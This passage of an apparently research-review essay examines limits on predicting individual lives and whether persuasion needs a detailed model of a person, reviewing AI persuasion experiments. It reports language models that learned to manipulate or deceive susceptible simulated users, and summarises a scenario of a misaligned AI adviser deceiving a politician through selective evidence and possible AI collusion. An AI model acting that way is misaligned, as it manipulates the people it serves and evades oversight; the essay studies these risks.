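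The model trained on other participants' choices had a lower error, 0.24, but it achieved this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. The other simulations tended to choose whatever would earn the most money, while real people were often more generous. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show the values people express but not how they act when money or their reputation is at stake. They propose adding records of what people do, such as everyday computer use.

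## Predicting lives and everyday behaviour at scale

Researchers mostly test digital twins on people's survey answers. Sociologists have tried to use records of thousands of people's earlier lives to forecast what will happen to them years later. Other researchers have studied much shorter forecasts, such as where someone will be in an hour.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017, researchers competed in the Fragile Families Challenge to predict how children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. The data came from a study that had interviewed more than 4,200 US families six times since the child's birth. Contestants could use 12,942 variables from the first nine years, such as family income and teachers' reports. They were also given the age-15 results for 2,121 of the children and had to predict the results for the rest.

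In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report how well 160 teams predicted six outcomes: a child's grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", the family's material hardship, and whether the family had faced eviction, a parent had lost a job, or a parent had taken job training. The best R² was 0.19 for grades, about 0.2 for material hardship, and around 0.05 for the other four. An R² of 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, and an R² of 0.19 means the typical error is only 10% smaller than that.

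The best models were only slightly better than a simple one that used four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine.

Other outcomes were also hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

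Some outcomes were much more predictable. The R² was 0.62 for the child's height, 0.53 for household income, and 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent. But a model with a single variable usually did almost as well as the best of the thousands of models. The median gain in R² from using the best model was 0.01, and it was only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. For height, a model using only the child's sex had an R² of 0.33, but it matched the best model's 0.62 when the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine.

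Measures that combined several answers were also easier to predict, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02 for the other outcomes, probably because random variation in single answers partly cancels out. This gives some support to premise 4, although the difference is small. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and data on only about 2,100 families, so newer methods might do better.

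### Where the errors came from

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the error of such forecasts into two parts. Let X be everything on record about a child, Y the outcome, and f(X) the forecast. Then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²],

where E means the average over all children. The left side is the average squared error. On the right, the variance term is the "irreducible error", which comes from children with identical records having different outcomes. The rest is the "learning error", which comes from the forecast missing the average outcome of such children.

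For example, suppose two children have identical records, and their grade averages turn out to be 2.0 and 3.6. The best forecast for both is 2.8, which has a squared error of 0.64 for each child. If a model predicts 3.0 instead, the average squared error rises to 0.68. The extra 0.04 is learning error, which a better model could remove, but removing the 0.64 would require more information about the children.

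To find out what the records had missed, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. One girl, whom they call Bella, began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. That term he had been attending his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother sent him back upstairs and his grades recovered. In both cases, the important event happened after the last data the models could use.

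Other information existed by age nine, but the survey had missed it or recorded it too roughly. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Hennessey had said she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available. That answer didn't distinguish ordinary distance from a relationship in which her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police.

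These stories show how such errors can arise, but not how large each kind is. Explaining a child's grades after the fact is also easy, which the researchers tried to limit by having someone who didn't know the grades lead each interview. They didn't find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts.

Adding variables can reduce the irreducible error but also make learning harder. With 1,000 variables, a model that allows each pair to interact has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the contestants had data on only 2,121 children to learn from. Adding data on more children reduces only the learning error.

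### Predicting deaths from Danish registers

National registers cover far more people than a survey can. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) used Danish records of jobs, incomes and hospital visits from 2008 to 2015. They turned each person's records into a sequence of events, much like words in a text, and trained a transformer called life2vec to fill in missing events. They then trained it further to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the next four years.

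News reports gave life2vec's accuracy as 78%. This figure is the average of the share of deaths that the model predicted and the share of survivors that it predicted would live. Random guessing would score 50%. The scores in Savcisens and colleagues' 2023 preprint imply that life2vec predicted about 70% of the deaths, and that about one in three of the people it predicted would die did so.

The same scores imply that about 8% of the people in the test died. Life2vec's predictions were therefore correct for roughly 87% of the people tested, but predicting that everyone would survive would have been correct for about 92%. Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* makes a similar point about how accurate that guess is at these ages.

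A death rate of 8% is also much higher than normal for this age group. The test group was a "semi-random" subsample, according to the supplement to the published study, so it probably included more deaths than a random sample would. In a population with a more realistic four-year death rate of 1.5%, the same rates of hits and false alarms would mean that only about one in twelve of the people flagged would die.

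Life2vec was much better at ranking people by risk. Given one person who died and one who survived, it would assign the higher risk to the one who died 84.5% of the time, according to the researchers' interpretation of one of their scores. A model that used only age and sex would do so 65% of the time. An older type of neural network reached 83.4% with the same sequences, so most of the improvement came from the data.

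The researchers looked at five people who died although life2vec had predicted that they were very unlikely to die. Two had accidents, and the others died of brain cancer, cervical cancer and a heart attack. Life2vec also did poorly at predicting how people would answer ten questions about how outgoing they were. Its scores were all below 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Who will have a child?

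In the largest contest with register data, Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands (PreFer), 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as F1 scores. F1 combines the share of new parents that a model finds with the share of its "yes" predictions that are right, and a perfect model scores 1.

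| Data | People with known outcomes | Basic demographic facts | Stated plans only | Best model | Simulated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government registers | 5.9 million | 0.19 | Not recorded | 0.59 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Survey | 1,382 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86–0.94 |

The best register model found 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of its "yes" predictions were wrong. The best survey model found 66%, and only 9% of its "yes" predictions were wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair because births were more common in the survey group, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach. After the researchers corrected for this, the survey model still had an F1 score of 0.63. The register model also made larger errors when the researchers tested both models on the same people.

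The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they planned to have children. Answers to this question alone gave better forecasts than decades of records on work, income, housing and family. When the researchers removed the question, the other survey answers could not make up for the loss.

More advanced methods didn't help. A version of life2vec and a language model trained on life histories each scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below a standard method based on decision trees. Adding more people to the training data made little difference beyond about 100,000. Adding the register model's forecasts to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both kinds of data, so the registers contained some information that the survey lacked.

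Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceilings in the table by simulating couples who follow their plans perfectly. In the simulation, whether a couple has a child in time depends on chance in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. The real ceilings may be lower, because people change their minds and couples separate. They could also be higher if medical data could predict some of what the simulation treats as chance. Either way, the best models fell well short of the ceilings.

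Newer models are designed to predict whatever happens next in a person's life. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model trained on long-running surveys. The model correctly predicted both the type of the next recorded event and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases, more than twice the rate of the next-best model. Some of these events, such as finishing school, follow a fairly fixed timetable. The model did worse for people in their twenties, when many events happen close together.

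A person's writing may also contain information missing from registers. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that predictions from essays by British people born in 1958 were about as good as, or better than, those based on genetic data or expert assessment.

### Where someone will be in an hour

Forecasts of everyday movement look far more successful. In 2010, Chaoming Song and colleagues published a well-known estimate that people's locations are up to 93% predictable. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) describes their data as three months of phone records from 50,000 people, which showed roughly where each phone was when its owner used it.

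Song and colleagues divided the records into hours and estimated the entropy of each person's sequence of locations from how often patterns repeated. For a typical person, this left about 0.8 bits of uncertainty about the next location. They then used Fano's inequality to turn this entropy S into a limit on accuracy. Suppose a predictor is right a fraction Π of the time, and the person visits N places. The uncertainty is greatest if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other N − 1 places, so

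S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1),

where H(Π) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability Π. The ceiling is the highest Π that satisfies this. With 0.8 bits of entropy and 80 places, for example, it is 93%.

This is an estimate of what the best predictor could achieve with those records, and no program had reached it. Guessing that each person was at their usual location for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time.

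The ceiling depends heavily on the length of the time step. Suppose someone moves four times a day, and a forecaster always predicts that they will stay where they are. With hourly steps, the forecaster is right 20 times out of 24, or 83% of the time. This rises to 97% with ten-minute steps and 99.7% with one-minute steps, although the forecaster still misses all four moves.

*Entropic measures of individual mobility patterns* (2013) points out that, for this reason, the entropy falls towards zero as the steps get shorter. Hourly steps, however, can miss short stops, and 41% of stops during urban trips last less than an hour. Predictability also depends on the size of the areas, since it is easier to predict which city someone will be in than which building.

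*An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) avoids the time step by measuring how predictable a person's next location is when they move. The ceiling on accuracy is then only about 71%, which suggests that the higher earlier figures mostly reflect people staying where they are. Even 71% may be too optimistic for predicting when a commuter will break their routine, because many moves are trips between home and work.

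### Predicting people from their contacts

Information about a person can also come from other people. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, applied a similar method to the words in Twitter posts. They estimated that a predictor using the past posts of both a user and the user's contacts could guess the user's next word at most about 64% of the time. With the contacts' posts alone, the limit was about 61%, which is 95% of the limit with both. Posts from eight or nine contacts were about as useful for predicting the next word as the user's own posts.

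This weakens premise 3, because friends' posts may still reveal a lot about someone who posts nothing. But part of the overlap is common English, which strangers' posts would also provide. The figures also aren't an upper limit for a modern language model, which has learned from far more text than these posts contain.

Contacts can also make outcomes harder to predict, because people influence one another. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Their best models explained less than half of the variation, even with detailed data on the users, their past success and the content of the posts.

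They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network. Forecasts could be much better if the predictor knew exactly how appealing each post was, but small errors in that estimate sharply reduced the best possible accuracy. But these results are about crowds. A post's success can depend on thousands of people's choices, and a model could predict most of those choices fairly well and still be badly wrong about the total.

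### Why the results differ so much

Things that rarely change are the easiest to predict. Most people are in the same place as an hour ago, and tall nine-year-olds usually become tall teenagers. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) gives the example of a scientist's h-index, the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Forecasts of it look accurate because it never falls, even if the model has little information about the scientist's future work. But predicting that nothing will change misses every case where someone loses a job or has a child.

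Forecasts also get worse the further ahead they extend, because more can happen in the meantime. When Charles was nine, there was no record of where he would do his schoolwork six years later. Someone who checked on him every week would have known, before his grades came out, that he had moved to the basement. A system that keeps observing a person can make many short-term forecasts instead of one long-term one.

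A forecast can also be useful for ranking people even if it is a poor guide to what will happen to any one of them. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 6% of the families in the Fragile Families training data had faced eviction. Suppose a model correctly gives a tenth of the families a 22% risk and the rest a 4.2% risk. Its R² is only 0.05, about the same as the best result in the contest, although the first group is five times as likely to face eviction. A charity with limited money could use this forecast to decide whom to help, even though any given family in the high-risk group will probably not face eviction.

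### What a measured ceiling can show

*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), which set out the plan for PreFer, argues that a contest with many different researchers probably reveals the current limits of a dataset, not just those of one team. The results fit this view, since very different methods had similar scores and combining the best ones didn't raise the scores. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents. This suggests that the main obstacle was missing information or chance. But the contest took place in 2024 with limited computing power, and all the entrants could have missed the same patterns.

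*As good as it gets?* describes a way to estimate the smallest possible prediction error without finding the best model. The method uses pairs of people with nearly identical records but different outcomes, because any predictor that treats similar records similarly must be wrong about at least one person in each pair. It is harder to apply with thousands of variables, because hardly any two people are alike. A pseudorandom rule would also break its main assumption, since a tiny change in the input can change the output completely.

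The ceilings from the phone studies depend on a different assumption, that a person's habits stay the same over the whole period. One later study lowered the ceiling for predicting movement to 88%, but found that simple models exceeded it for some people. The researchers thought this was because those people's habits had changed.

Any ceiling also applies only to the variables the researchers had. A system that could talk to people could ask about their plans, as in the Dutch survey, and might also have their messages and phone data. The poor results are therefore good evidence that survey and register data are little help in predicting most events years ahead, but weaker evidence about what a system could predict if it followed someone closely.

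As with digital twins, more advanced models helped little in these contests, which suggests that computing power was not the main obstacle.

Predicting how someone's life will go is also different from predicting how they will react to events. To forecast Bella's grades, a system would have had to foresee both her father's death and her reaction to it. Her reaction might have been quite predictable to someone who knew her well, even though his death was not.

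## Whether manipulation needs a detailed model of the person

Contrary to premise 5, a manipulator can change what someone does without a detailed forecast of what they will do. A doctor can't say which of 1,000 patients will have a heart attack, but can prevent some of the attacks by giving all of them the same pill. Being able to forecast what someone will do also doesn't mean being able to change it. An observer might be certain that a commuter will catch the usual train and have no idea how to stop them.

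### Forecasting a choice and changing it

Suppose half of a café's customers order tea and half order coffee, and the owner can't tell who will order which. Each order carries 1 bit of uncertainty. If the owner stops selling coffee, nearly all of these customers will order tea, so the uncertainty almost disappears even though the owner has learned nothing about any of them.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd showed in 2000 how much a controller can gain by observing the system it controls. Let X be the system's state and C the controller's action. Then

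ΔH(observing) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X;C),

where ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy, and "blind" means the most the controller could achieve without looking. Each bit of information about the system therefore adds at most one bit of control. This limits what a persuader can gain by knowing someone, but not what it can achieve with a message that works on almost everyone.

Knowing the person helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose half the people in a town are parents, and a campaign has two leaflets. The first persuades 30% of parents and 20% of everyone else, and the second does the reverse. Sending everyone the same leaflet persuades 25% of the town, while sending each person the better one persuades 30%. If the campaign can guess who is a parent only 56% of the time, it will persuade 25.6%, hardly more than with no information. If the first leaflet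 worked better on both groups, knowing who was a parent would not help the campaign persuade more people, even though it would help to predict who would be persuaded.

A persuader can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is just over 50%. Real attempts are not independent, since someone who has refused once may become suspicious. A fraudster who doesn't care who falls for the trick has an easier task. A message that fools one person in 1,000 will fool about ten people in 10,000, and the fraudster doesn't need to know in advance who they are.

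A persuader can also use feedback instead of a long-range forecast. By watching each reaction, they can correct small errors before they grow, just as someone could nudge the chaotic number after every doubling.

### The good regulator theorem

A well-known theorem seems to support premise 5. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", a manipulator would need a model of its target.

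They proved something weaker. In their set-up, a regulator sees the system's state S perfectly and chooses an action R. S and R determine an outcome Z, and the best regulators make the entropy of Z as low as possible. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) explains that the theorem covers only the simplest of these best regulators.

To prove this, suppose a regulator switches between two actions in the same state, and the actions lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always taking the action that leads to the more common of the two outcomes, so it was not one of the best regulators. A best regulator may still switch between actions that lead to the same outcome, but this is needless complexity. The simplest of the best regulators has one response to each state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

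"Model" here means only that function, which can give the same response to many different states. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20°C responds the same way to every cold room, and it can't forecast when someone will open a window. If one sales pitch were the best response to every customer, a salesperson who always used it would count as a model of all of them.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that the original theorem doesn't establish what its title claims. They prove a broader version for agents that see only part of their environment. In their version, an agent regulates successfully if it and its environment can start in an acceptable combination of states and remain in acceptable combinations. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief about which states the environment might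 be in, and these beliefs update consistently as the agent receives new input.

However, Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer supplies this interpretation and that the model may be trivial. Every successful persuader may therefore have a "model" of the person in this sense, but neither theorem determines how detailed that model must be.

### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how AI persuades comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell people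 whether their partner was human.

The toughest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of humans moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
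|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

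The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

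So the AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much information it gave, not from a better understanding of each person. If it had understood people much better than the debaters did, it should have kept some of its lead even with short replies. The human persuaders also did no better when they said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions instead of facts.

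The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers did not compare an AI that had personal data with one that did not, and every AI could read what its partner wrote. They had also told the AI to focus on information. Shorter replies leave less room to answer a person's particular objections, and people felt less understood by the slower AI, although their ratings of its arguments fell further.

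A large volume of information may partly replace knowledge of the person. As one possible explanation, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to make one that suits the listener. Suppose one argument in ten would move a particular person. Twelve arguments chosen at random would have a 72% chance of including at least one that would move them, and 37 arguments would have a 98% chance. But their data can't rule out other explanations. For example, a long list of arguments may make a case look strong.

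The fourth experiment involved small amounts of real money. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, each person decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. People who had talked about the charity made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

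The AI also could not reliably persuade any given person. Among people who had opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. That is a large difference, but just over half of the opponents still did not support the statement after talking to the AI.

### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

Other researchers have given personal data to some persuaders and withheld it from others. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people held short debates with a human or GPT-4. Some of these opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human without them. When GPT-4 also lacked the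 facts, its odds were 22% higher than the human's, a difference that could be due to chance.

The relevant comparison for premise 5 is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues first reported that this difference was statistically significant, but their *Author Correction* (2026) says that this was a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. The experiment is therefore consistent with personal data being either useless or very useful.

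In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. They tried three ways of personalising the conversations. All three used the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and two also used facts such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

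Smaller studies have had mixed results on whether personalisation helps. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage when GPT-4 tailored political messages to people's attributes. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, they say this doesn't rule out effective personalisation, and that later models or other methods may do better. By contrast, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites two groups of researchers who found that messages matched to people's personalities were more persuasive, though one group reported only small effects.

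Two studies suggest that personalisation can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), an AI debater that relied on personalisation alone was less persuasive than one with simple instructions, but one that combined personalisation with statistics did better than either.

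The results differ partly because the studies differ in size. Salvi and colleagues had only 50 debates in each of their 12 conditions, too few to measure a modest effect accurately. The 0.43-point gain in the larger study is much more certain, but it is only about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation.

The length of the messages may matter too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it had to choose its arguments carefully, and facts about the person might have helped it choose. In the larger study, the models could make many arguments without predicting which would work. This would explain both results, but neither study tested it.

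The studies also measure only the value of extra data supplied before the conversation. A model without this data can still learn about the person as they talk. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Some of that gain may come from responding to the person, and some from having room for more information.

Finally, the studies use different kinds of personal data. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests this may explain the conflicting results, and cites arguments that personality traits and moral values are more useful than demographics. There is still little evidence to settle this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

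### Persuading people without working out what they think

A persuader could manage without advance data about someone if it were good at finding out what they know and want. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game. The persuader tried to get a partner to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about the proposals and withholding others. Sometimes the persuader could see what the partner already knew and valued, and otherwise it had to ask or infer.

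The first partner was a simple program that always chose the best option given its fixed values and the facts it had. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, won 65% of games when it was shown the program's knowledge and values, but only 6% when it was not. Revealing facts at random would win up to about 7.5% of games. Human persuaders won 22% with that information and 29% without it, so they were much better than o3 at discovering what they needed to know.

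This weakness mattered much less against real people with their own values. Without information about its partner, o3 did about as well as human persuaders, winning 43% of games to their 37%, a difference that could be chance. It did so even though it asked, on average, fewer than one question per game about what its partner knew or wanted. It revealed about twice as many facts as the humans did.

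But o3 won 94% of games when it also had its partner's answers to a few survey questions, compared with 54% for humans with the same information. This is the largest apparent benefit of personal data in any of these experiments, but also among the least certain, because o3 played only 18 games with the information and 23 without it. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. The game may also exaggerate the value of such data, since the whole task is to choose facts that fit someone's values.

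### Steering people by their reactions

A system can also start with a model of people in general and adapt to one person's reactions. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict how people play simple games. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer that network's choices, and tested the adversary on new players.

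In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes paid out. The adversary set when each option paid, but had to give both the same number of payouts. It got people to choose a target option about 70% of the time. In another game, it arranged a sequence of symbols so that people made more mistakes when deciding whether to press a button. In the third, it influenced how much people invested with a partner, either to increase its own earnings or to make the earnings more equal.

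This gives premise 5 some support, because the adversary depended on a predictive model. But that model was built from other people's games, and the only information it needed about each new player was how they had played so far. The adversary also didn't need to make players' choices predictable. If someone independently chooses the favoured option 70% of the time, each choice still has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. The adversary also controlled the rewards and had access to every response, advantages that are rare outside a laboratory.

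Manipulation can also emerge without anyone designing it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded this behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

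The models therefore needed only a little information about each user. Knowing whether someone belongs to a group that makes up 2% of users provides only 0.14 bits on average. Real people may be harder to sort than simulated ones, but finding susceptible people is much easier than predicting everything a person will do.

### The debate over superhuman persuasion

Gietelink Oldenziel doubts that superhuman persuasion is possible, mainly because he thinks the skill has a low ceiling. He sees no clear examples of people with extraordinary persuasive talent. Famous politicians usually succeed in only one political environment, and hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to. Beyond a fairly low level of skill, he says, salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. A few players can be far better than everyone else at chess because it has clear rules and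 little noise, whereas persuasion is noisy and people resist it.

The 2026 experiments support part of this view. Human persuaders from the same group differed little in ability, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and coaching barely helped the debaters. But the AI's average effect was 4 points above the highest estimate for any individual human. So it is possible to be more persuasive than the best humans in short text conversations, at least for a persuader that can write faster than they can.

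Progress beyond that may be slow. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would move opinions by another 1.6 points. But they found larger gains from changing how developers train a model after its initial training, so computing power alone is a poor guide to how persuasive later systems will be. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and methods in their experiments would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination.

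One reply to Gietelink Oldenziel agrees with him about mass persuasion but not about individuals. There is plenty of data online about almost everyone, and the writer guesses that a system with enough of it could persuade people of more than they could persuade themselves. The experiments so far give this little support, but they haven't tested it properly. Most gave the AI a few demographic facts, some survey answers or a short explanation of someone's views, and none gave it years of private messages.

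According to the same reply, a persuader could exploit people's incoherent preferences. For example, someone might prefer Rome to Paris, Paris to Lisbon, and Lisbon to Rome. A travel agent who noticed this could charge a small fee for each booking change, and the customer could pay three times and end up with the original trip.

If many people share an inconsistency, exploiting it doesn't require a detailed model of anyone. For example, the framing effect in the digital-twin experiments shifted people's average answer, even though the twins couldn't predict individual answers. Finding an inconsistency specific to one person would take much more information, and none of these experiments tested whether AI can find one.

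Another reply is that an AI only has to be slightly more reliable than the best human persuaders if it can talk to a large share of a community at once. The people it persuades would then influence one another. The experiments show that AI can beat experts, but not that it could reach so many people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that few people may be willing to spend 14 minutes in such a conversation without being paid.

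### Persuasion by a trusted adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on any single conversation being especially persuasive. It imagines a politician whose AI adviser has often been right. The AI is trying to make the politician distrust a longtime human adviser. It raises doubts about the adviser, a report and several emails seem to confirm them, and a staff member who also relies on AI repeats them. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies only the weakest arguments. The politician has no particular reason to suspect the claim about the human adviser more than the AI's earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true.

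The post answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly, and the post replies that officials already use it widely. The second is that people are stubborn. The post replies that people usually benefit from trusting a very capable adviser, so those who distrust it will fall behind. The third is that someone will expose the lie. The post replies that people often keep false beliefs after others try to correct them, and that the AI may control which corrections they see. A rival AI could reveal the deception, but only if doing so served its goals and it was able to.

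The post assumes the worst case, in which powerful AIs try to deceive people and may cooperate with each other. It suggests precautions such as not giving the AIs used across a government a large shared memory, and having outside researchers test whether models tell the truth. It claims only that an AI could persuade most people of something slightly outlandish, not that 1 + 1 = 3.

This kind of influence would need much less prediction than premise 5 suggests. An adviser that chooses what someone reads doesn't have to predict exactly how they will react to each report, because it can watch the reaction and choose the next report accordingly. Part of the argument also has experimental support. In the 2026 conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

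None of these experiments tested the rest of the argument. The people in them had no history with the AI, could look elsewhere for information afterwards, and mostly returned to their earlier opinions within months. An adviser who repeated a claim every week might make the new opinions last, or might make people suspicious.

### Long relationships and costly decisions

Almost nothing is known about persuasion over years of regular contact. Such contact would give a system more data and more chances to correct its mistakes, which would probably make people easier to predict and influence. But a closer relationship doesn't always mean more control. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changes to an AI's emotional language or personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity.

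Few studies have examined high-stakes decisions either. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) comes closer to everyday life by using decisions that participants really face, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. But it measures their beliefs about the decision, and someone can agree that they should resign without doing it. Trying to make people resign for an experiment would be unethical, so evidence about such acts will probably have to come from outside the laboratory.

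Premise 5 is most plausible for acts like these, especially when the persuader must influence one particular person and has only one chance. A message that moves average opinion by 13 points could easily fail to move that person, so the persuader would need to know what would persuade them. None of these experiments shows that an AI can work that out.
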